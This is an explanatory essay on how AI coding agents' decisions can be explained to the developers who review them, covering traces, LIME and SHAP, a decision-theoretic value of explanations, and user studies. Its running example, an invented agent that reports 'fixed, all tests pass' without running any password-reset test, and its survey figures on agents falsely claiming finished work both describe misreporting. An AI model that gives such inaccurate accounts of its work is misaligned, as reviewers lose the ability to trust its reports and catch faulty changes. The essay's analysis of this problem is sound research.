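# Explaining an AI agent's decisions to the developers who review them

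## Agents, their decisions and the engineers who review them

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a shell or a code editor. In software development, agents now read and sort bug reports, change code and report back. A developer, here called the reviewer, must then approve, correct, merge or reject what the agent did or proposes to do. The reviewer did not write the code and often did not watch every step, so they depend on an account of what happened and why. The account is useful to the extent that it improves the reviewer's decisions.

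Most older research on explaining AI concerned systems that make one prediction from one input. An agent acts over many steps, so engineers also need to know why it picked a particular tool, why it switched approaches, and where things started to go wrong. *From Models to Systems* (Roth, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) argues that an explanation must therefore cover the whole system, including which tools the agent used and how their results influenced what it did next.

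### How an agent works

*AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent as a foundation model (a large general-purpose model) joined to a loop that observes an environment, plans, calls tools, updates a memory and checks outcomes. In simplified form, a coding agent's loop begins when the model receives a request and a list of tools it may call. The model writes text that includes a tool call, such as a command to search the code for a word. Ordinary software runs the command and adds the result to the model's input. The model reads the longer input and writes the next call, and the cycle repeats until it writes a closing message instead.

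Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, write such a run as a sequence

τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, s_T)

where s is the agent's internal state at a given step, a is the action it takes and o is the observation that comes back. They define success and failure over the whole sequence, since an early misreading can sit unnoticed until a later step depends on it.

The trace records the run's messages, tool calls, results and any reasoning text. In *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) sort its contents into user queries, tool inputs, tool outputs, reflections, errors and the final response. They do this partly to separate what the agent wrote from what the environment returned. Reviewers have good reason to do the same, because nothing in the agent's loop forces the two to agree. For example, the model can write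 "all tests pass" in its closing message even though the test runner printed "failed".

### Two kinds of decision

In an invented example, an agent receives the ticket "Users are logged out after resetting their password". The agent labels it a bug for the authentication team rather than expected behaviour. It then changes the check that determines when a session expires and reports "fixed, all tests pass", although it has not run any test of password reset.

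The label is a task classification, meaning a decision about what kind of task the agent has, who should handle it or how risky it is. The label is less obvious than it looks, because many services deliberately end a user's sessions after a password reset to lock out an intruder who knew the old password. The edit is an action choice, a decision to take one step rather than another. The agent could instead have changed the code that handles resets, written a failing test first, or asked whoever filed the ticket what they expected to happen.

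Either decision can be wrong while the other is sound. If the logout was a deliberate protection, even a flawless edit removes it. If the ticket does describe a bug, the agent may still have changed the wrong check. The two decisions also need different explanations. The agent classifies a text by picking from a short list of labels, using only that text, but it chooses an action from an open-ended set of possible steps, based on everything it has read and done so far.

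### Three moments of review

A reviewer can step in before an action, during the run or after it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) gives the best recent picture of what developers do at each of these points. It surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, half of them daily. Its percentages are best read as rough, because they are self-reports from a convenience sample recruited through LinkedIn and the survey platform Prolific. The researchers also discarded almost two thirds of the 583 submissions, most of them because respondents had finished implausibly fast.

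The agent pauses to ask permission before actions such as running a command or modifying a file. Among respondents, 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was lowest for reading secrets and other sensitive files (21%) and highest for access to the internet or connected tools (36%). Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest. The sample was too small to distinguish this difference from chance.

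During a run, 57% watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. They stepped in mostly because the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or had changed more than they asked (51%). Fewer stepped in because of a risky or destructive command (34%). In the password case, someone watching the run who knew that the logout was deliberate could have stopped the agent before it changed the session code.

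Afterwards, developers do something closer to ordinary code review. Respondents compared the output with the requirements (63%), inspected diffs, the line-by-line listings of what changed (56%), and relied on automated tests (38%). About half found it hard to spot problems in code that looks plausible, and 41% often encountered agents that claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken. A diff can't expose a false report of "fixed, all tests pass", because it lists the edited lines but not the commands the agent ran. The trace can, but only 20% of respondents reported logging or auditing what their agents did.

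### What can serve as an explanation

The most readily available explanation is the stated reason, which is the agent's own account of why it made a decision. The model that made the decision also generates this account, either as reasoning text while it works or in a message afterwards. In *Useful but Unwieldy*, Catalan, Dizon and colleagues (2026) asked 36 software engineers and engineering students about the reasoning text that coding agents display. Each participant read one sample exchange with the agent Cline, and the researchers interviewed four of them afterwards. Participants valued the text as a way to see into and question the agent's output, but many found it too long or too technical, and one compared it to an agent talking to itself. Several turned to it mainly when the output looked wrong. This saves time but would fail in the password case, where the output looks fine. Chaduvula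 and colleagues also point out that such text is self-reported and may not be faithful, meaning that it may not give the real cause of the decision.

The trace itself can also serve as an explanation. Logging software records the commands and results during the run, so that record does not depend on the model's description of them. The trace also contains the model's reasoning text, but a timestamp doesn't make that text more reliable. A trace is good at showing what the agent did and in what order, but the reader mostly has to infer why from a record that may be very long.

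Reviewers therefore use summaries. A summary is made by selecting from the trace, or from the part of it still in the model's input, and that selection can mislead. Often the agent writes the summary itself, as its closing message. If the message is "Fixed, all tests pass", the reviewer would not learn from it that none of the tests concerned password reset, even if every test the agent ran did pass.

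Another system can instead produce a post-hoc explanation, one made after the decision. Vineis and colleagues built a system of this kind that works from the trace alone. A language model first breaks the user's goal into separate requirements. For each requirement, at each step, the system then records whether

- the agent's next action treats the requirement as settled,
- anything the agent itself wrote supports that,
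- anything the environment returned supports it.

Every "yes" needs a pointer to a specific place in the trace. Without one, the item remains unresolved. The three yes-or-no items have eight possible combinations of answers, four of which count as consistent. The other four are mismatches between what the agent acted on and what the evidence supports. A second component turns the report into a short narrative.

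For the ticket, one requirement would be that users stay logged in after a reset. The agent treats this as settled in its closing message, but no tool output bears on it. If the agent had earlier written that its edit fixes the problem, the system would label the requirement "self grounded", meaning resolved from internal evidence only. That label counts as consistent, so a reviewer who looked only for mismatches would miss it. If the agent had not written this earlier, the system would report a mismatch. Human and automated judges rated the system's narratives more faithful and more complete than ones that a language model wrote when simply asked to explain the trace. "Faithful" here means true to the trace, and the system does not check whether the agent's final answer is correct. It is also meant more for end users than for developers.

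Feature attribution comes from the older tradition. It scores each part of the input, such as a word, by how much it counted towards a classification. LIME, a well-known method, makes many copies of the input with some words removed, records how the classifier's output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. The simple model's weights are the scores. SHAP, another method, averages the difference a word makes to the classifier's output across many combinations of the other words. For the ticket, the scores might show that "logged out" and "password" made the classifier more likely to choose the authentication team.

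Chaduvula and colleagues tried both methods on a classifier that sorts job advertisements into IT and non-IT. When they perturbed the data, the ranking of important words stayed fairly stable for a simple statistical model (a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 is an identical ranking) but was less stable for a small neural network (0.61). On agent runs, attribution could indicate which broad kinds of fault were associated with failure overall, but it could not reliably locate what went wrong in a particular run. They think scores for a single step can be informative if accompanied by the actions the agent considered and the state it was in. A reviewer could not learn from a list of influential words in the ticket why the agent edited the session-expiry check and left the reset code alone.

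### What developers ask for

The standard list of questions that developers have about AI coding tools predates agents. It comes from *Investigating Explainability of Generative AI for Code through Scenario-based Design* (2022), for which Sun, Agarwal and colleagues held nine workshops with 43 participants at IBM. Seventeen had the job title of software engineer, and most of the rest were researchers, data scientists or software architects. Each group saw real output from either GitHub Copilot or the code translator TransCoder. The facilitator then asked what a fictional engineer called Alex would want to know about the AI. Sun, Agarwal and colleagues sorted the questions into eleven categories, listed here from most to least frequent.

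| Category | Typical question |
|---|---|
| Input | What can it work from, and how specific must I be? |
| Output | What will the code be like, and will tests come with it? |
| How (global) | How does it generate code in general? |
| Performance | How correct is the result, and how long does it take? |
| How to | How should I change my request to get better code? |
| Control | Can I set preferences, for instance for packages? |
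| Why / why not | Why did it produce this, or why did my input fail? |
| Data | What code did its makers train it on? |
| System requirements and impact | What hardware does it need, and can I use it in a closed-source project? |
| Limitations | Which situations does it not cover? |
| What if | What would it return for invalid input? |

Questions about input were the most common, at about 16% of the total, and "why" questions ranked only seventh. This is probably partly because Alex was new to the tool, and a newcomer wants to know how to use a tool before asking why it did something odd. Participants usually asked why in response to a surprising or suspicious output, which fits what Catalan and colleagues heard from users of agents four years later. The list doesn't cover which files a tool had changed or which tests it had run, because the tools of 2022 returned code and took no actions.

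Grafana Labs' *4th annual Observability Survey*, published in 2026, found that 95% of respondents thought it important that AI tools explain their reasoning, including those who chose "somewhat important". Grafana Labs sells software for observability, the practice of monitoring running systems through the data they emit, and collected 1,363 responses between October 2025 and January 2026. The question gave sources, query logic and confidence levels as examples of reasoning, so a respondent who only wanted to see the database query behind a chart would have agreed as readily as one who wanted a full account of a decision. Grafana recruited respondents through its own website, newsletters, social media and events, and at other conferences. They run systems rather than review agents' code.

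Grafana Labs' *AI in observability in 2026* (2026), which analyses the same data, reports that 77% of respondents saw value in AI that takes autonomous action, while 15% were sceptical of it, about three times the share for any other use. Respondents evidently want explanations but are also willing to let the tools act.

None of this shows that explanations help. Grafana asked people what they considered important but did not compare the decisions they made with and without an explanation. People who want an explanation also may not read all of it. One engineer in Catalan and colleagues' study admitted to getting too lazy to read everything in the reasoning text.

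## What it means for an explanation to be useful

An explanation is useful if it leads a reviewer to merge more of the patches (proposed code changes) that work, and fewer of those that don't, than they would have merged without it. Many studies instead measure how readers feel about an explanation, usually with rating scales, but these ratings are poor predictors of the decisions readers make.

### Satisfaction, trust, understanding and prediction

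*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) compared actionable explanations with placebic ones, which have the form of a reason but give the reader nothing to act on. Participants performed better with the actionable kind but were about equally satisfied with both. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), people who draw up nurses' rotas welcomed the explanations and looked at them, but their acceptance of the AI's recommendations and their confidence in their decisions did not change significantly.

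People can also give lower ratings to explanations that lead to better results. Participants in *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) gave feedback to an agent and then chose whether to delegate to it. Overall satisfaction did not differ significantly between three kinds of explanation. The group that saw examples with a salient contrast delegated most often and ended up with the best-scoring agents. But when asked whether the explanations had helped them see how their feedback changed the agent, this group gave lower ratings (4.55) than people who saw the agent in the situation they had commented on (5.06).

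More trust improves decisions only if the system is trustworthy. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) found that developers trusted an AI reviewer more when its explanations appeared inline, next to highlighted code, than when it gave none. Trust ratings don't measure whether the developers caught more of the AI's mistakes. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that persuasive explanations made people rely more on the AI's predictions. Reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on correct ones, and average accuracy did not improve.

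*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports similarly that the better an explanation convinced users that an answer was correct, the worse they were at spotting wrong answers. One format was an exception. Users called it helpful 72.4% of the time, and in those cases they were more accurate, and trusted wrong answers less often, than when they called any other format helpful. Readers can therefore be right about what helps them, but their opinion alone doesn't show that an explanation is useful.

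Developers can also feel confident about a change they have misread. Rasoi is a tool that shows a coding agent's structural changes as visual diffs. In *Rasoi* (2026), several developers said it improved their understanding of their own code without making them trust the agent more. This makes sense, since someone who understands a change better may find more wrong with it. But the developers were reporting their own sense of understanding, which could be wrong.

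A reviewer can also predict an agent's behavior without being able to judge its work. For example, if an agent ends every run with "fixed", a reviewer can predict its closing message perfectly but still not know whether the patch works. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) argues for measuring perceived predictability separately from trust and usefulness, and cites work in which perceived explainability correlated closely with trust but only modestly with accuracy.

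### The merge decision in numbers

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, turn the definition into quantities that a researcher can estimate. They start from a decision problem, which here can be an invented choice about whether to merge an agent's patch. Its parts are:

- a state s, the fact the reviewer doesn't know (the patch is correct or faulty);
- an action a, which here is the reviewer's and not the agent's (merge or send back);
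- a utility u(a, s), the score for taking that action in that state;
- a prior p(s), how common each state is;
- signals, meaning anything the reviewer can observe before acting, such as the diff, a test result or an explanation.

Say that merging a correct patch scores 1, merging a faulty one scores −3 and sending a patch back scores 0. Of the agent's patches, 70% are correct. A reviewer with no information about the individual patch has to treat all of them alike. The best they can do is

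R(∅) = max over a of Σₛ p(s) · u(a, s)

Merging every patch scores an average of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−3) = −0.2 per patch, and sending every patch back scores 0, so R(∅) = 0. A reviewer who always knew which patches were correct would merge only those and score an average of 0.7.

A signal V lets the reviewer treat patches differently. An ideal reasoner sees the signal's value v, updates the probability of each state by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the highest expected score. The average result is

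R(V) = Σᵥ p(v) · [max over a of Σₛ p(s | v) · u(a, s)]

and the value of the signal is R(V) − R(∅).

Suppose the signal is a test passed by 95% of correct patches and 20% of faulty ones. Then 66.5% of all patches are correct and pass, and 6% are faulty and pass. A reviewer who merges whatever passes scores 0.665 − 3 × 0.06 = 0.485.

The test is valuable because it changes what the reviewer does. With these scores, merging is the better choice only if the patch has more than a 75% chance of being correct. A pass raises the chance from 70% to about 92%, and a fail lowers it to about 13%. Evidence that raised it only to 74% would be informative but useless here, because the reviewer would still send the patch back.

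A report that always reads "fixed" leaves the chance at 70%, so its value to an ideal reasoner is 0. A reviewer who believes it and merges everything scores −0.2, which is worse than sending everything back without a report.

| What the reviewer goes by | What they do | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| A report that always reads "fixed", believed | Merge everything | −0.2 |
| No information | Send everything back | 0 |
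| The test | Merge what passes | 0.485 |
| Perfect knowledge | Merge what is correct | 0.7 |

The test's value also depends on the stakes. If merging a faulty patch lost only 1 point, perhaps because the patch was easy to revert, merging everything would score 0.4 and following the test would score 0.605. The test would then be worth 0.205, less than half as much as before. A fuller calculation would also subtract the reviewer's time, including time spent checking.

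Real merge decisions may depend less on this kind of evidence. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined fixes that coding agents proposed for slow software. Whether a project merged a fix varied with the agent's track record there, how often the project had merged other agent contributions, and whether the fix removed or added code. The study detected no association with the fix's description, tests or measurements. These are associations in one snapshot of data, and the study may have missed some. If the result holds, though, good evidence from an agent might make little difference to whether its fix is merged.

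### Three values of an explanation

Guo, Ustun and Hullman define three values, which answer different questions about the same explanation.

The theoretic value is the most that anyone could gain from the information about the case:

theoretic value = R(X) − R(∅)

where X is all the information about the case that the decision-maker could in principle use. In the merge problem it is 0.7 if the diff and the surrounding code settle whether a patch is correct. This value doesn't depend on the explanation at all. It tells a researcher whether the decision leaves room for any explanation to help. If 99% of patches were correct, merging everything would score 0.96 and perfect knowledge 0.99, so even a superb explanation could add no more than 0.03.

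Guo and colleagues compare explanations by splitting this total in two. The first part, R(Z) − R(∅), is what the explanation Z conveys on its own, and the second, R(X) − R(Z), is what the reader must still get from the case. An explanation that conveys a lot on its own won't necessarily work best in practice, because another may do more to help people use the remaining information in the case.

The human-complementary value allows for what people already manage unaided:

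human-complementary value = R(X) − R(Aᴴ)

Here Aᴴ stands for the decisions people make without the explanation, and R(Aᴴ) is the score an ideal reasoner could reach from seeing those decisions alone. If reviewers already run the test and merge what passes, R(Aᴴ) is 0.485, and 0.215 remains to be gained. An explanation that reports the test result adds nothing to the score. Suppose the explanation instead names a requirement that no test covers, and this exposes half of the faulty patches that pass, without flagging any correct ones. The score rises to 0.665 − 3 × 0.03 = 0.575, a gain of 0.09. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) suggests finding the signals that human decisions leave unused and designing explanations that direct attention to them.

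The behavioural value is what actually happens when people get the explanation:

behavioural value = B − B₋

B is people's average score with the explanation and B₋ is their average score without it, ideally measured in an experiment that assigns the explanation at random. Both groups must see the same AI output, or the comparison will mix the explanation's effect with the output's. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) separates the two effects by revealing the prediction and the explanation in stages.

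The behavioural value can be negative, as it is for a reviewer who would have sent everything back but merges everything after reading "fixed". It can also exceed the theoretic value. If reviewers were already merging everything, perfect information would raise them from −0.2 to 0.7, a gain of 0.9. Guo and colleagues treat this as a sign of poor task design, because people who do worse than the no-information policy could improve just by learning the base rate. Telling these reviewers that 30% of patches are faulty, and the loss from merging a faulty one, should raise them to 0 without any explanation.

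### Why an ideal reasoner needs no explanation

Guo and colleagues' Proposition 1 concerns an explanation computed only from the input X and the AI's output Ŷ. It states that

R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

so an ideal reasoner who has the input and the output gains nothing from the explanation Z. The proof is short. Since Z is a fixed function of X and Ŷ, anyone who knows those two can work out what the explanation will be. Reading it can't change the probability of any state, so it can't change the best action or the expected score. Guo and colleagues derive the result from a theorem of the statistician David Blackwell, by which processing a signal can never make it more informative, whatever the decision. By the same argument, even the AI's output is worthless to an ideal reasoner who has all of its input.

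The ideal reasoner is an extreme case, since it knows how often each combination of signals occurs with each state and computes without effort. Explanations can therefore still be useful to real people, but the proposition implies that an explanation of this kind can help only because people don't use all the information they already have.

Whether the proposition covers an agent's explanation depends on what the reviewer can see. Suppose the agent reports that the password-reset test failed halfway through its run. A reviewer with only the ticket and the diff, no matter how clever, could not have deduced this, because the result also depends on code and settings that neither one shows. If the reviewer has the whole trace, the fact is already in it, and the report only saves them from searching for it.

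The reviewer may also have information the agent lacks, such as that the logout after a password reset was a deliberate protection. X has to include this private knowledge for R(X) to be a true upper limit. Researchers rarely know what the private knowledge is, so Guo and colleagues suggest adding people's decisions to the model's input as a stand-in. If adding the decisions raises the ideal score, people had information that was missing from the model's input.

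They also sketch, without testing, how explanations could help people who fall short of the ideal. Some readers get only a noisy version of the information, like a reviewer who skims a long diff. An explanation helps them if it makes the same belief easier to reach. Others have sound beliefs but act on them erratically, perhaps for lack of time, and an explanation can help them judge whether to follow the AI's output. A reader who knows nothing about how the AI's outputs relate to the truth has no basis for judging either the output or the reasons given for it, so the explanation has to give information about the state directly, such as the probability that the patch is correct.

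### What the framework finds in existing experiments

Guo and colleagues applied these measures to two earlier experiments with people. In the first, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. Some saw a heatmap of the words that mattered most to a classifier, others saw similar reviews as examples, and others saw a heatmap of randomly chosen words. In the second, participants judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive or negative, with one of four kinds of highlighting. Guo and colleagues also built a new task, an alignment audit to determine whether a small language model had been trained on toxic comments. The audit's explanations came from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into separate features that can be described in words.

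| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy, percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive reviews | Heatmap | +10 (7 to 13) |
| | Similar examples | +8 (4 to 11) |
| | Random heatmap | +7 (3 to 10) |
| Sentiment, books | Four kinds | 0 to +1 |
| Sentiment, beers | Four kinds | −2 to 0 |
| Alignment audit | Top feature | 0 (−1 to 1) |
| | Top three features | +2 (1 to 3) |
| | Top five features | +4 (3 to 5) |

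The framework offers a reason why results differed between the first two tasks. People were poor at spotting deceptive reviews, and their unaided decisions captured only about a fifth of the theoretic value. The real heatmaps and the examples carried information that those decisions lacked. In the sentiment task, almost none of the explanations added information to people's own decisions. Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted this failure if applied before the study. They recommend first testing a sample of people without explanations to see what those people miss.

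That advice seems sound, but the evidence for the method's predictions is thin. It consists of two studies whose results were already known. The benchmarks also depend on an algorithm that groups similar texts. Without it, the ideal reasoner would memorise the answers.

The random heatmap raised accuracy almost as much as the real one, and the two intervals overlap widely, even though highlighting words at random shouldn't help anyone identify which words matter. Some of the benefit must therefore have come from something other than the classifier's reasons. Perhaps any highlighting made people read more carefully. That effect would still count as useful under the definition, but it isn't evidence that the content of the explanation helped.

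In the alignment audit, the top three features carried about 96% of the theoretic value. Guo and colleagues simulated the decision-makers with the language model Qwen3-14B. These simulated decision-makers captured little of that value, though their accuracy kept rising as they saw more features. The audit demonstrates the method but provides no evidence of how well a human auditor would do.

### The meta-analysis of 370 studies

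*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis in which explanations brought no significant gain in decision quality. It covers 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, reported in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Guo and colleagues cite it in arguing for their framework, but they describe the 370 effect sizes as "370 studies".

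Vaccaro and colleagues express each effect as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores in units of their standard deviation. People working with an AI outperformed people alone by 0.62 when the AI's output came with an explanation (95% interval 0.51 to 0.73) and by 0.65 when it didn't (0.52 to 0.78). But they did worse than whichever performed better alone, the human or the AI, by 0.25 with explanations and 0.21 without.

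The published figures show no detectable benefit from explanations on average. But they compare one set of studies with another, and the two sets may differ in their tasks, participants and AI systems. Measuring the behavioural value requires comparing the same task with and without the explanation, which this analysis can't do. The results also varied greatly between studies, so explanations may help in some settings and harm in others. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may wish to give explanations less attention, but a comparison of this kind is weak support for that suggestion.

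Explanations may be more useful when people find out whether they were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the same 74 papers in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. Human–AI combinations with explanations but no feedback on outcomes did worse than the better of the human and the AI alone (g = −0.31, 95% credible interval −0.48 to −0.11). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive but uncertain (0.30, from −0.18 to 0.48), and it rests on only 24 effect sizes. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so the link may have other causes. Vaccaro and colleagues' table lists 142 effect sizes involving explanations, while Berger and colleagues count 172 from the same data.

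If the link is causal, it is a problem for code review, because a reviewer usually learns that a merged patch was faulty only when something breaks, perhaps months later, and seldom learns that a rejected patch was fine.

Newer evidence on generative AI is more favourable. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and code studies, yielding 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). Like the older result, this is a comparison across studies, and the researchers call it exploratory because they tested many characteristics without correcting for the number of tests. Both the older null result and this one are therefore weak evidence on whether explanations from today's systems help.

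### Learning, maintenance and accountability

People often want explanations even when they have no decision to make. A developer may want to learn how an unfamiliar part of the code works, and a team may want a record for future maintainers. Code review already serves these purposes. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that over 95% of AI agents' review comments concerned improving code or detecting defects, whereas human reviewers also commented to build understanding and pass on knowledge.

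Guo and colleagues' framework is broader than accept-or-reject choices. It requires only that there is some true state and that the decision-maker is uncertain about it. One of their examples is a developer debugging a model, where the action is the revised model and the utility is its accuracy on new data. A natural extension is to add up scores over later occasions t and over everyone i who uses the explanation:

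wider value = E[Σᵢ Σₜ u(aᵢₜ, sₜ)] with the explanation − the same sum without it

This also accounts well for learning. Suppose a reviewer reads, too late to affect the merge, that an agent's tests never covered password reset, and starts routinely asking which requirements the tests leave out. If this habit adds 0.09 points to each of their next 20 merge decisions, as in the invented example above, the explanation was worth 1.8 points even though it did nothing for the patch it described. To measure this, a researcher would have to test reviewers later, on new patches and without the explanation.

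Maintenance is harder because nobody knows which decisions will come up. Guo and colleagues offer a partial solution for yes-or-no states. The stakes of a decision determine the threshold of belief at which a person switches from one action to the other, such as the 75% in the merge problem. An explanation that does at least as well as another at every threshold is at least as good for any decision about that state. But a maintainer faces many questions, such as why a check exists or what will break without it, and someone has to choose which to test. A direct test of a tool like Rasoi would give developers a bug to fix some weeks later and compare those who had used the tool with those who had not.

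Much of the value of explanations for accountability also comes from improving decisions. If the agent's change to the session check lets an intruder stay logged in, an investigator must decide whether to revert it, whether to restrict the agent and whether the reviewer should have caught the problem. An accurate explanation can improve all of these decisions, although it now helps the investigator rather than the reviewer. A record may also help even if nobody reads it, because people who expect others to examine their approvals may take more care. A comparison of teams with and without such records could detect this effect, but a study that only showed people finished explanations would not.

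Judging an explanation only by how it changes what people do leaves out the idea that people are sometimes owed a reason. A user whose account was broken into may be entitled to know why, even if the answer won't change what anyone does. We could also score an explanation for giving a reason at all, but then a report that always reads "fixed" would earn that score too, unless the score also depended on the reason being true.

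## Explaining how an agent classified a task

A reviewer can accept an agent's label, replace it, or repair the classifier, which may be a small trained model or a language model with a prompt and a list of labels. Unlike the first two options, a repair affects every later task, so it is worth the effort only if the mistake is likely to recur.

### What each decision needs

Before accepting a label, a reviewer mainly needs to see the evidence for it in the ticket. They can find it easily in a one-line ticket, but in a long report with logs attached, it helps if the explanation quotes the relevant sentence.

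To relabel a task, developers also need to know which label to use instead. The best candidate is usually the label that the classifier ranked second, so the explanation should give the evidence for that label too. This makes the explanation contrastive, meaning that it shows why the classifier chose one label rather than the other.

To repair the classifier, developers need to know what would have changed the result. If a ticket goes to a different team when someone deletes the sender's signature, the classifier relies on something it should ignore. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. It classified 94% of the test posts correctly, but for one post the influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the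 training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. Someone who checked only the labels would have found nearly all of them correct and had no reason to suspect that the classifier used such words.

In the password case, the ticket read "Users are logged out after resetting their password", and the agent labelled it a bug for the authentication team. Here is a useless explanation of that label:

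> I labelled this a bug for the authentication team because users are having a problem with their passwords.

Users would complain about a deliberate logout in the same words, so this gives the reviewer no help in telling a bug from expected behaviour. A useful explanation might read:

> I labelled this a bug because users lose their session after a reset. My second choice was "expected behaviour". The ticket does not say whether the logout is deliberate. I would change the label if a security rule ends sessions after a reset.

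A reviewer who knows of such a rule can relabel the ticket at once, or check for one if they don't. If the same mistake keeps happening, the explanation also suggests giving the agent the security rules. The reviewer can test the explanation's last sentence by adding the rule to the ticket and running the classifier again. If the label is still "bug", the explanation was wrong about what would change it.

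### How LIME scores words

Feature attribution automates a cruder version of this test, in which a program removes words from the ticket instead of adding facts. LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, needs only the classifier's outputs and not its internal workings. It runs the classifier on many copies of a ticket x, each with a random selection of words removed, and fits a simple model to the results. Copies closer to the original get more weight in the fit. The simple model is linear and may use only a small number K of the words, and its coefficients are the scores. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

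Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

over all the copies z, while using at most K words. Here f(z) is the classifier's probability for the label and g(z) is the simple model's estimate. The weight is π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where D measures the distance between the copy and the original and σ sets how fast the weight falls off with distance. Because close copies count for more, the scores describe how the classifier behaves around this one ticket. A word that matters here may not matter for tickets in general.

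Suppose that we vary only two words of the password ticket, with these invented results:

| Words removed | Probability of "bug" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.80 |
| "password" | 0.70 |
| "logged" | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.30 |

The simple model 0.30 + 0.40 (if "logged" is present) + 0.10 (if "password" is present) fits all four rows exactly. LIME would show that both words count towards "bug" and that "logged" counts four times as much as "password".

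Real classifiers are rarely this simple. Another classifier might respond only to the phrase "logged out", giving 0.80 when both words are present and 0.30 otherwise. If all four copies have equal weight, the best linear fit starts at 0.175 and adds 0.25 for each word present. It estimates 0.675 for the intact ticket, which is too low, and 0.425 with one word missing, which is too high. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear model may not describe a strongly non-linear classifier faithfully, even close to the ticket. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the copies and showing users the result.

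Unlike LIME, SHAP divides the credit among the words using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing what a group of players earns together. Its scores therefore always add up to the difference between the actual output and a baseline. For the "logged out" classifier, SHAP would start from a baseline of 0.30 and give each word 0.25, which adds up to the correct output of 0.80. But a reader might still conclude that removing "logged" alone would lower the output to 0.55, when it would actually fall to 0.30.

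LIME removes words at random, so its scores can also change from one run to the next. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this random sampling as one source of uncertainty in LIME's explanations, though Ribeiro and colleagues had expected the weighting to make the method fairly robust to sampling. As a precaution, developers can run LIME twice and ignore words whose scores change a lot.

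Even a perfectly stable score wouldn't help much with the password ticket, because LIME and SHAP score only the words in the text. The decisive fact is that the logout is deliberate, and the text doesn't include it.

### A survey at a bank's software company

Softtech, the software subsidiary of the Turkish bank IsBank, receives about 350 issue reports a day and divides them among about 53 development teams. Help-desk clerks assigned the reports until January 2018, when a system called IssueTAG took over. Aktas and Yilmaz (2020), in *Automated Issue Assignment*, found that IssueTAG was slightly less accurate than the clerks (83.1% against 86.4%) but saved about five person-months of work a year and shortened the time to resolve an issue by about 20%.

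Soon after the launch, staff phoned to ask why certain reports, especially wrongly assigned ones, had come to their teams. Aktas and Yilmaz had not foreseen these questions, and responded by using LIME to show the six words that most influenced an assignment, with bars showing how strongly each word counted for or against the chosen team.

To evaluate these explanations, they gave 14 members of staff up to ten assignments each, all of which the person had handled in the previous week. Participants saw the report, the chosen team and the explanation. They called the explanation helpful for understanding the assignment in 123 of 130 cases (95%). They also rated how trustworthy each assignment was:

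| Rating | Correct assignments | Wrong assignments |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy or very trustworthy | 109 | 10 |
| Not sure | 8 | 2 |
| Untrustworthy | 0 | 1 |

Participants' trust was nearly useless for deciding which assignments to accept, because about 92% of the assignments they trusted were correct, compared with 90% of all assignments. However, 13 wrong assignments are too few for a precise estimate.

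Aktas and Yilmaz believe the wrong assignments looked right because the reports lacked necessary information, so staff would have made similar mistakes themselves. This is plausible, and it also happens in the password case. If so, six words from the same report can't supply the missing information. The survey had no group that worked without explanations, so it can't show whether the word lists increased people's trust in wrong assignments.

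The one wrong assignment that a participant caught shows how explaining the classifier's second choice can help. The participant objected that "telegram", a term the bank uses when creating a credit account, should have counted in favour of the chosen team, but LIME showed it counting strongly against. Aktas and Yilmaz then looked at the explanation for the second choice, which was the correct team, and found that "telegram" was the strongest word in favour. They think the participant could have picked the right team if she had seen both explanations, but they did not test this.

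### Rating explanations of bug labels

A much larger study examined the distinction between bugs and everything else, on which the password case also turns. Ledel and Herbold (2022), in *Studying the explanations for the automated prediction of bug and non-bug issues*, set out the design before collecting any ratings. A language model called seBERT would classify issues from open-source projects as bugs or non-bugs, and LIME and SHAP would each highlight the ten most relevant words or groups of words. Three of the researchers would then rate every explanation on four criteria:

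- related: the important words have a clear relationship to the predicted label;
- unambiguous: the words appear in their correct sense;
- contextual: the important words are connected to each other;
- insightful: the explanation gives insight into how the model works.

Each criterion scores −1, 0 or +1, so the total runs from −4 to 4.

The finished study covered 3,090 issues from 38 projects. The median rating was 2.67 for SHAP and 2.00 for LIME. SHAP probably did better because it could highlight whole phrases. In one request to improve support for ZIP files, SHAP marked the passage that described the improvement, while LIME picked out single words, including "when" and "cryptic".

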